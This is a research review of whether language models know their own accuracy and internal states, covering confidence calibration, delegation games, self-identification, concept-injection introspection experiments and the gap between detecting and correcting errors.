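In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer pulled two of these explanations apart. They trained ten small open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to predict their own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions came from academic exams, medical exams and arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. The models answered without a chain of thought, so the researchers could read the probability of every option directly. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option. Its output consistency was

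consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of its probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option, right or wrong.

Yax and colleagues first asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage, without any additional training. These percentages had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). They then gave each model some extra trainable weights and a linear readout of its final activations, and trained both to predict accuracy. On topics held out of training, the correlation rose to 0.73. The comparison changes both the training and the way confidence is measured, so some of the gain may come from replacing the written percentage with a readout.

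On held-out medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). It predicted success when it reliably chose the right option, and often when it reliably chose a wrong one. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, although its real accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, which was also held out, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

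The arithmetic result reflects how close the test questions were to the training data, rather than anything special about arithmetic. The held-out category was multiplication by a single digit, and the training questions included harder multiplication and equally easy addition. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, were further from the training questions. When Yax and colleagues gave medical and academic questions to the models they had trained on arithmetic, the predictions went back to following consistency. Across 38,581 individual questions, predictions followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

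Early in training, predictions tracked consistency on every question set. On the academic and medical sets, they began to track accuracy only later, and only on the training questions. Moving the readout to the middle of the network lowered the overall correlation to 0.55 and removed most of the accuracy tracking, but predictions still tracked consistency. This rules out the possibility that a readout at the end of the network was just copying the answer probabilities computed there.

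Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking a first-person form of metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. Accuracy tracking is closer to a third-person form. It resembles the knowledge of a colleague who has checked someone's sums for years and knows that the person makes mistakes in long division, but not what they are thinking. Such knowledge can be very accurate, but it covers only the areas where someone has checked the answers.

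The experiment used small models, compressed to save memory, that answered factual questions with fixed options. After the training they could no longer answer questions, so the original model gave the answers and a modified copy made the predictions. Frontier developers grade their models on far more material, so those models could have learned their own track records across a much wider range of questions, but nobody has yet run this experiment at that scale.

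### Why a stable bias looks like knowledge

Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times and gives the same wrong answer 95 times. A confidence score based on consistency, measured as the share of matching answers, would be 95%, while the model's accuracy is at most 5%. (The entropy formula gives about 0.82 if there are four options and the other five answers are spread evenly.) A model that knew the correct answer and gave it 95 times would get the same score.

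A hypothetical model answers 100 questions with four options each. It knows the answer to 70, guesses at random on 20, and on the last 10 a bias leads it to the same wrong option every time. On average it gets 75 right, including five lucky guesses. Of its 25 errors, 15 come from guessing and 10 from the bias.

Withholding every answer with low consistency removes all the guesses and raises accuracy from 75% to 87.5% on the remaining 80 answers. The confidence score looks respectable, with an AUROC of 0.77. But the filter removes only the errors that had no consistent direction, so every remaining error is a biased one.

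Yax and colleagues suggest why training did not fix confident errors. A model learns from text that contains mistakes, so it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and both may leave the same internal trace. They conclude that such errors "may not be detectable from the inside". The experiment gives this some support, because training would have rewarded the model for using any signal in its activations that marked a confident error, but the model learned none that carried over to unfamiliar topics. A different method or a larger model might still find one.

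Despite this finding, developers can still catch biases they already know about. A model trained on graded examples of a particular bias can learn that its answers in that area are often wrong, as the arithmetic models learned which sums they could do. This method can't catch unknown biases, because there are no graded examples of them. A stable error is also not necessarily a systematic bias, which shifts answers in the same direction across many questions. A model that consistently gets one date wrong may only have read a wrong date. Yax and colleagues did not test for biases, so although their result shows that consistency-based confidence would miss them, it doesn't show how often this happens.

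Ordinary stated confidence seems to have a similar weakness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that models' verbal ratings better predicted whether they would commit to an answer when they could opt out than whether the answer was right.

### Confidence in use

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. The game tests whether models act on their confidence when the team's score depends on it. Ackerman used 447 graduate-level science problems and 500 obscure factual questions, and presented both sets in multiple-choice and short-answer formats.

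Ackerman found that a model's choice to answer or delegate a question had a correlation of at most 0.3 with whether the model had been right on that question before the game, and of at most nearly 0.5 with how widely it had spread its probability over the options. We would expect the second correlation to be higher if delegation depends on how settled the model is and only indirectly on whether it is right. The comparison is loose, though, because the analysis of spread covers only multiple-choice questions and models that expose their token probabilities. Those probabilities were also a mediocre guide to correctness, with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75, so a model that followed them perfectly would still often have delegated the wrong questions.

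Models also followed misleading cues. For nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation, models delegated more where they were more accurate. Several models, for example, delegated more of the factual questions that asked for a number, although they did better than average on those. OpenAI's models almost always answered too often instead of delegating. Some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman suspects that this is a habit from post-training and a likely reason for GPT-5's weak performance.

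By the simplest measure, a team succeeds if it outscores its better member working alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Most teams scored well below what their better member would have scored alone.

In the Second Chance Game, where a model must avoid repeating an answer it cannot see, even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. They were also more likely to change when they had been unsure the first time. Ackerman points out that human intuition suggests the opposite. Someone who can tell what they would have said should find it easiest to avoid an answer they were sure of.

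These results probably understate the confidence signal available to the models. When models chose to answer in the Delegate Game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given before the game, so the uncertainty Ackerman measured earlier did not exactly match their uncertainty when they decided. The tests do establish that most of these 2024 and 2025 models have a usable signal, but habits and surface cues often influence their decisions more strongly.

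### Questions with no right answer

Exam questions normally have a correct option, so a model that always picks one does well, but medical problems don't always come with a right answer to choose. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaMedQA, a benchmark that adds confidence ratings to multiple-choice medical questions. Some of its questions are missing the correct option, and others can't be answered from the information given. All twelve models tested had serious difficulty recognising these cases, and gave confident answers even when every option was wrong.

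*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 on 1,373 questions with two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4.1-nano and the much stronger GPT-5.5:

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
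| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 does better than GPT-4.1-nano on every measure, and its AUROC of 0.819 is high compared with those in the earlier studies, so "lack essential metacognition" is too strong a description of it. However, much of the improvement in Brier score comes from higher accuracy. A model that was right 84.9% of the time and always stated 84.9% confidence would score 0.128 without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5.5's 0.112 is only modestly better. GPT-4.1-nano scored worse than the 0.246 it would have got by always stating its own overall accuracy as its confidence.

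GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise about a third of the questions whose correct answer was missing and more than two-fifths of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers remained high. These errors are the most relevant to bias because choosing an option when none is correct is a shift in one direction, and it follows from a habit that exams reward. They have little effect on the overall calibration figure, since the habit works on most of the benchmark's questions.

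The comparison covers only two models, which differ greatly in size and age, so it can't show what produced the improvement. GPT-5.5 is also no longer a flagship, so these scores are better read as a lower bound for the strongest models of late 2026 than as an estimate of their performance.

### Confidence that follows the situation

Debates can test a model's confidence almost independently of its factual knowledge. Prasad and Nguyen paired ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek Chat, for 60 three-round debates on policy motions. After each of its speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Since exactly one side wins each debate, well-calibrated bets should average 50 over many debates.

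The models' opening bets averaged 72.9, rising to 83.3 by the final round, after they had read their opponents' arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with bets above 75.

Prasad and Nguyen overstate the last result when they call it a logical impossibility. Each model bet before seeing the opponent's speech for that round, so two reasonable debaters could both have expected to win. But incomplete information can't explain the average bet, because calibrated bets must average 50 overall, whatever each side has read.

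Models might have started out confident partly because they rated themselves above a particular opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, with a prompt saying that the opponent was equally capable. Bets still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet started at 50.0 but rose to 57.1, so giving them the right number corrected the average opening bet without stopping bets from rising. Bets may rise because a model is working from text that includes the best case it could write for its own side, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The bets also had no consequences, and all ten models are from 2025 or earlier.

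Models make the opposite error when they judge their knowledge of the past. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models about 2,226 American facts tied to specific dates, including monthly inflation figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. One question asked for the value alone. Another paired each value with a claim, so the model chose between, say, "3.0%, and I know this" and "3.0%, but I'm guessing". For the accuracy score, they dropped numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's figure, and weighted the Federal Reserve decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would not score well. Chance accuracy was about 27%.

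GPT-5 got 76% of the controlled facts right but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know.

GPT-5 may have denied knowing some answers it got right because it read the word "know" strictly. The four options lay close together, and a careful person might pick 3.0% as the likeliest figure without claiming to know it. But a strict reading doesn't explain the change over time. Among the facts GPT-5 said it did not know, it got 75% right for the period its training covered well and 33%, near chance, for the period after that. Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake, claiming to know about events up to early 2023 even though its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021.

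Qian and colleagues then added an instruction to answer as if on a given date in the past. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 still drew its answers from the same source but described them differently. This is a serious problem for anyone testing a model's forecasts on past events, because remembered outcomes then look like predictions. It also shows that a model's claim of ignorance can reveal little about what it has stored.

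### What longer reasoning does

Most leading models now write a long chain of thought before they answer. This usually makes them more accurate on hard problems, but it can make their confidence less informative. Suppose a model without reasoning gives its most common answer in 80% of samples when that answer is right and 50% when it is wrong, so a lower rate suggests the answer is wrong. If reasoning leads the model to a firm conclusion on every question, both rates might rise to 98%. More of its answers would be right, but the rate would no longer help distinguish them from the wrong ones.

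Ackerman's tests show a slight sign of this effect. Models in thinking mode put nearly all their probability on one option, and their decisions to delegate tracked their uncertainty less closely than those of models answering directly. Ackerman notes that an internal signal of doubt could still have existed earlier in the reasoning, before the model settled on an answer. Liu and colleagues review research that found that reasoning models hallucinate with high confidence, and that faulty reflection can reinforce an error or bias instead of removing it.

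Other evidence points the opposite way. In the test by Cao and colleagues, models' confidence ratings usually tracked accuracy more closely after reasoning than before it. That makes sense when the reasoning exposes weak points, such as a derivation that the model abandoned twice. In the debates, Prasad and Nguyen found no relationship between overconfidence and whether a model was a reasoning model.

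These results don't strictly conflict, because they concern different signals. Reasoning seems to make the probability of the final answer less informative, since by then the model is only writing down a conclusion it has already reached. The confidence rating a model gives after reading its own working can still improve. Neither signal helps much with a stable bias. If the same bias shapes every step, the working will contain no abandoned derivation for the rating to reflect.

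### What models know about themselves

A model might know how capable it is in general, apart from any doubt about a particular answer. The evidence on this is recent, and most of it suggests that models lack this knowledge.

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 5 December 2026) describes quick tests of the latest Claude and OpenAI models. When asked which model they were, without the background instructions that normally tell them, the models named the right family but not the version, and could not tell whether they were a small model or a flagship. They also estimated their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. Recent models generally underestimated their scores.

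The more revealing test gave the models web access and let them run code, so that they could measure their own capabilities, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from a model working out its training cutoff and concluding that it must be one of the models released after that date, an inference any outsider could make.

Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself comes mainly from descriptions of earlier AI systems in its training text. This would explain the underestimates, because text about AI always describes older and weaker models. It also fits the third-person knowledge that Yax and colleagues describe, except that the track record here is that of earlier systems. Models attempt enormous numbers of graded tasks in post-training, but apparently learn little about their own abilities from them. The explanation is a hypothesis, and the tests were informal.

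Not knowing its product name is a minor failing in a model, and self-monitoring could not supply the name. A survey of 190 models, *who do llms self identify as*, found that about 60% gave a name other than their official one at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Some of the mistakes clearly come from training text, as when DeepSeek V3 calls itself ChatGPT.

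Recognising one's own work is a better test, and models do badly at it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether models could identify which system had written a given text. Although the models could generally name their own model family, most of their guesses were GPT or Claude, whoever the author was. Their reasoning often associated well-written text with those two families, so they were judging prestige instead of recognising their own work.

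### Compared with people

College debaters also overestimate their chances of winning. In the debate study, Prasad and Nguyen compare their models with students whom Meer and Wesep studied in 2007. The students put their chance of winning at 65% on average, which is less overconfident than the models' 72.9% against mixed opponents and about the same as the models' 64.1% against copies of themselves. In those evenly matched debates, four of the ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek Chat, had average opening estimates closer to 50% than the students' average.

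The students' estimates varied much more than the models', with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with about 8. Prasad and Nguyen take this to mean that people adjust to circumstances while models are overconfident regardless of them. That may be right, since some students did face weaker opponents, but careless guessing would also produce a wide spread. Without knowing who won, we cannot tell which group's bets were more informative.

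Most of the other tests have no human results for comparison. Ackerman has not run the games with people but lists this as future work. People are expected to judge their memory for facts more accurately than their ability to reason through a problem. The models did not, but it is only a guess that people would do so in these games.

People and models may also share the underlying limitation, since Proust's review gives evidence that human confidence tracks self-consistency. Yax and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which Caziot and Mamassian (2021) studied people's confidence in what they had seen. The parallel is loose, because Caziot and Mamassian measured how likely a person was to give the same answer again, while Yax and colleagues measured how a model spread its probability over the options.

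## Whether models can observe their own internal states

A model's confidence can be accurate even if the model doesn't observe its own processing. For example, a model might say that its answer for the population of an obscure village has a 30% chance of being right, but an outsider who knows that models do badly on obscure places could give the same rating. Ackerman's controls for how difficult a question looks in the Delegate Game addressed only part of this problem.

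A model's report about its internal state is introspective if it depends on the state itself, rather than on text that anyone could read. To test for introspection, researchers need a fact about the model's internal state that can't be inferred from the text.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025), a sceptical paper, describes their method. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its output would be for a given prompt. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. If both models relied only on those facts, they should have predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The first model did better, and Binder and colleagues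 concluded that it had privileged access to itself, meaning information that an outsider lacks.

A model could get this advantage without observing itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, as Binder and colleagues also did, that the model may work out the answer it would give and read off the second character, much as a person can predict whether they would laugh at a joke by running through it in their head. The other model can't do this, because it would arrive at its own answer instead of the first model's. The models also learned the skill through fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that models have it without that training.

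Outperforming one other model is also a weak test of introspection. Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter test, under which a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Singh and colleagues describe some apparent successes that fail this test.

### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback with people, a screen shows someone a live readout of signals from their own body, and they learn to regulate them. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model short first-person sentences, some of which described wrongdoing, such as telling a crying baby that one hates her. For each sentence x they recorded the activations at one layer, h(x), and measured how far these pointed in a chosen direction w:

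s(x) = w · h(x)

Ji-An and colleagues computed a score from a model's activations for each of a set of sentences and labeled each score high or low. In a fresh prompt, they showed the model some sentences with their labels and asked it to label a new one. The prompt included the labels but not the activations. The model still did considerably better than chance, and when instructed to shift the scores, it could do so to some extent. The researchers took these results as evidence that models monitor and control their own activations.

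Singh and colleagues object that the labels still depend on the sentence, because the sentence produces the activations they come from. Ji-An and colleagues found some of their directions by training a classifier to separate wrongdoing from harmless conduct. A model could predict those labels from whether the sentence describes wrongdoing, as any reader could.

To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the wrongdoing labels before training the classifier. The resulting direction was still a real feature of the activations but no longer corresponded to anything in the sentences' meaning. A model that could read its own activations might still have predicted the labels, but accuracy fell almost to what it would be if the model always chose the more common label.

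Ji-An and colleagues had also used the directions along which the activations varied most, chosen without reference to wrongdoing. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the input words before the network's layers process them. The classifiers matched or beat the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the task doesn't require access to anything the layers compute.

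Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which set a model's knowledge against a false claim in the prompt, for example that Rome is the capital of France. The models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their own internal processing favoured each answer. Gemma-3-27B predicted the strength of the true answer correctly 48% of the time and Llama-3-70B 46%. Classifiers that received only the representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", and no sign that the prompt contained a conflict, scored 57% and 50%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers were detecting how common the names are.

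These controls undermine the evidence for privileged access, but they do not show that models lack it. A model might be able to read some of its activations and still fail to learn an arbitrary direction from a limited number of examples. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the test could succeed.

The evidence that models can shift the signal has a similar weakness, because a model can change its activations by writing something different. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoided this by having Claude models write a given sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations represented the word more strongly when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to, though it was above baseline in both cases. Every model tested showed this pattern. This is good evidence that instructions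 can change internal processing separately from the output, but it isn't evidence of monitoring, because the models could do this without checking whether it had worked.

### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised the most influential test in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Concept injection leaves the text alone and changes the activations directly. The first step is to find a pattern that represents a concept, such as dust. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words:

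v = h(dust) − average h(other words)

Next, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model read the question and replied, with α setting the strength:

h → h + αv

The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the model's answers must come from inside the network. The test therefore establishes privileged access, which neurofeedback did not.

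A model with a pattern for dust injected into its activations will tend to talk about dust, which requires no self-observation. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an injected thought, not just what it was thinking about. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report an argument that detection is the best available test because a pattern for dust has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model named the right concept and reported the injection before writing the word for that concept. A model that wrote the word first could have inferred the injection from its own text.

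Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models falsely reported one. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, models stopped addressing the question and wrote about the concept as if it were really there. In VentureBeat, Lindsey defended the 20% rate, saying the experiment was "on hard mode" because Claude had not been trained on the task and had to do all its introspection in a single pass through the network.

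Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. Injections did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which counts against a general bias toward yes. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it mention the injected concept, such as dust, but Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The explanation in the original prompt did matter. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested introspection.

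Outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations, so they have repeated the experiment on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The results depend heavily on how they prompt the model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts while a Qwen-32B model processed an earlier part of the conversation. The model almost always denied afterwards that anything had been injected. But when they translated the intermediate layers into words, they found clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. After they added to the prompt a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections the model reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false reports.

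The document also made the model better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, raising the information in its answers from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the model's answers carried some information about the concept but were far from reliable.

Post-training may be one reason models deny injections. Macar and colleagues found that removing the internal directions associated with refusals improved detection by about 50%, and that adding a trained pattern to the activations improved it by about 75%. Singh and colleagues note that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-32B model for the task, and that it detected 95.5% of injections with no false reports. A model can therefore learn to detect injections, but the training may have created a special-purpose detector.

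### What the models detect

An injection makes a model's internal state unusual, so a model that can detect only that something is unusual would pass Lindsey's test. To test whether models can detect anything more specific, Singh and colleagues added trials with a "gaslight" prompt, a string of sentences insisting that the model is obsessed with a topic such as sushi. The prompt pushes the model towards a concept without directly altering its activations.

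Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could answer only that there was or wasn't an injected thought, and Llama did substantially better than Claude had. But both models also reported injections on gaslight trials. When Singh and colleagues added prompt manipulation as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell it from an injection. Llama was close to chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced the original result with two options but failed with three.

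This is a serious problem for the claim that the original result proves models recognise tampering. But the three-option test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gaslight instructions were in the prompt and a model only had to read them to answer correctly. Models that failed may have misunderstood the task or favoured one answer regardless, and a stronger model could pass without any introspection. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models, so the test also doesn't show whether Claude makes the same mistake.

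Singh and colleagues don't think passing would be enough to show introspection. They require second-order computation as well as privileged access, so a model's report must come from a representation about its own processing. Depending on activations isn't sufficient, because all of a model's outputs do, including its judgment that a film review is positive. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate without being introspective.

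Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, similarly distinguishes first-order leakage, where a change in the activations directly alters the report, from second-order access, where one part of the computation reads the state of another. Ferrara adds that the injection may change how the model processes the question, so that it answers a slightly different question instead of reporting on its state.

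Lindsey sets a comparable requirement and acknowledges having only indirect evidence that the Claude models meet it. Some of Lindsey's results fit a simpler possible explanation, in which the model detects that something is abnormal and the injected pattern then leads it to say the matching word. For example, Opus 4.1 reported an injection on 9 of 100 trials with random patterns, which represent no concept, although these had to be stronger than the concept patterns. This explanation would also explain why Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that open models could detect an injection without reliably naming the concept, often guessing a common word instead.

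Macar and colleagues give the best reply to the thermostat comparison. They examined how detection works inside the network and traced it to computation spread across many directions in the activations, so no single crude feature explains it. But this is still a mechanism for detecting anomalies, which is roughly what Singh and colleagues think the models have. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a sophisticated anomaly detector counts as self-observation.

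This is less of a problem under Nelson and Narens's definition, which depends on what a signal does. Even a simple detector would be part of a working metacognitive loop if it made the model hedge or check its answer. Singh and colleagues also say that the case for introspection would be stronger if the model used the detector in this way, and if there were evidence that the detector responds to relevant kinds of abnormality and not just to one correlated cue.

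Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to showing this kind of use. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident, but accepted it as intentional if Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that point. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the model must have used information from its earlier activations to decide whether to stand by the word. This is the strongest behavioural evidence for introspection in these studies, though a simple check of whether the word fitted the earlier activations might produce the same result.

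Later work on open models suggests that passing these tests may require less than it first appeared. Hahami and colleagues (2025) found that injections could bias models towards answering yes, which makes yes-or-no tests misleading. Lindsey found no such bias in a control test of Opus 4.1, so the problem may affect only some models. *Introspection or entropy?* concludes that current open models don't satisfy its conditions for introspection.

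Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, avoided the yes bias by asking models which of nine sentences the researchers had altered. OLMo 3 32B, tested before any post-training, chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. That was under the best conditions they found, with an injection at the start of the network four times as large as a typical activation. Moving the injection a few layers later cut accuracy to 37.7%.

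A simple classifier reading the same model's activations found the altered sentence 99.1% of the time. It was about as accurate after the model had seen only 8.4 billion tokens of training text, when the model's own answers were still at chance. Rubin and colleagues also found traces of the injection in networks with random weights, where a classifier's accuracy was 31.5% with a stronger injection and 11.5% without one. A network that has learned nothing can hardly be introspecting, so the trace is a by-product of how these networks are built. Training gives the model the ability to report the trace. This ability is real, but detecting such an obvious trace doesn't imply access to the subtler processing behind an ordinary answer.

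Pearson-Vogel's team argues in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* that injection experiments should be taken seriously because a model that can detect an injected concept can presumably access its naturally occurring activations too. This inference is weakened by the obvious trace that an injection leaves. Shiller (2026) repeated the experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection*, called the results "fairly messy", and concluded that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection. Shiller thinks the models most likely to introspect are ones that only their developers can test from the inside, which puts the burden on those companies to show that their models are different. Lindsey's Claude results come from 2025 models, so they don't settle the question for the strongest systems of late 2026.

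### Consequences for bias

Even a very good anomaly detector would probably miss a systematic bias, because a bias learned in training, unlike an injection, is part of the model's normal processing. If a model always rates a CV lower when it has a woman's name on it, nothing unusual happens inside the network when it does so again. The check in the "bread" experiment would fail for a similar reason. The bias shapes both the rating and the activations that precede it, so the two are consistent and the model would stand by its answer.

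More general introspection might not detect the bias either. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) presents evidence that models hold a privileged set of internal representations that they can report and use flexibly in reasoning. This supports the view that models have some access to their own states. But the paper also describes a much larger volume of automatic processing beneath those representations, so a model could report them accurately and still fail to detect a bias in the automatic processing.

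Without privileged access to what caused its rating, a model can judge its own reasoning only as an outside reader would. Suppose it marks down a woman's CV and writes that she lacks leadership experience. If someone then asks it to check for bias, it has only the CV and its written explanation, the same evidence a human reviewer would have. If the explanation sounds reasonable, both are likely to accept it. Scientific American reports that when Claude was asked how it had solved an equation, it gave a plausible answer by describing the textbook method, but this didn't match what had happened inside the network.

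Models may have some knowledge of how they make decisions. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.54 between GPT-4o's reports of how heavily it weighted different factors and the weights it actually used, although the model may have been recalling stored facts about its preferences instead of observing its decisions.

Testing from the outside can also be enough to find a bias. A reviewer who suspects that the name on a CV affects the rating can change only the name and compare the ratings. A model that can run copies of itself could do the same without introspection, if it had a reason to suspect the name.

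## Why detecting an error does not always lead to correcting it

Detecting a problem with an answer helps only if the model then acts on it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for describing AI abilities, lists error monitoring (noticing that one has made an error) separately from error correction (changing one's actions or strategy to fix it). Van Duijn and colleagues warn that the evidence for monitoring and the evidence for control are not equally strong.

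To improve an answer, a model needs an internal signal of the error, and that signal has to appear in its output or change what it does next. Any correction the model attempts also has to be right. Researchers have recently reported failures at each of these stages, though some of their experiments show less than the papers' titles suggest.

### From activations to text

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From the fifth layer onwards, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the two groups using the model's activations. Spelling may explain part of this, because names like Norlandia look invented. But one component of the network also separated obscure real things from famous ones almost perfectly, which is harder to explain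 by spelling. Yet the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

To test whether the internal difference could control the answer, Galeone and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for invented things and for real things, and added it to the activations while the model was writing. The model then refused less often, although it should have refused more often if it used this direction to decide when to refuse. They also built a detecting direction from words that tend to open cautious answers, such as "Unfortunately". Adding that one cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals on 50 real questions. "Failed control" therefore describes the averaged direction much better than the one built from words.

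They then measured the angle between the cautious-words direction and a direction that produces refusals. The cosine of the angle is 1 if two directions are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.12 for Gemma 2-2B and no more than 0.20 for three other models. Galeone and colleagues treat this small, stable number as a signature of the gap between detection and control. But both directions come from short word lists, and the lists overlap. Each word has a weight of 1/5 in one direction and 1/4 in the other. "I" and "The" pull the directions together, and "It" pushes them apart. If all the words' vectors were equally long and unrelated to each other, the overlap alone would give

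cos = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√0.4 × √0.5) ≈ 0.11

The consistency across models may therefore come mostly from the choice of words. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that the angle doesn't predict behaviour either. Llama 3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented thing.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for a similar gap in medicine using 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed attention. A classifier reading the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written replies flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues report the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures are on different scales. The AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks hazards above harmless cases, and 45.1% is the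 share of hazards the model caught at one level of caution. The replies also correctly left 84.4% of the harmless cases unflagged, so their score on the AUROC scale is about (45.1% + 84.4%) / 2 = 65%.

Even the gap between 0.98 and 0.65 is probably overstated. The program that graded the replies searched for keywords and often missed advice in the third person, such as suggestions to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With an improved version of the program, the measured share of hazards caught rose from 45.1% to 72.9%. The classifier's task was also easier than it seems, because a single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only where a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

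Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the missed hazards by altering the model's activations. Their best method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had previously detected. With another method, they identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards and set the top 20 to the levels typical of correctly detected hazards, which changed none of the model's answers. These results show the limits of the researchers' tools but little about the model's own control, because the model had no part in choosing the changes.

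In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems, sometimes replacing an earlier answer with a wrong one. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning. A classifier reading the activations detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. However, the same classifier could not predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Without extended reasoning, the models never hedged in their text, and when they were required to rate their confidence, their ratings collapsed to two extreme values with similar error rates.

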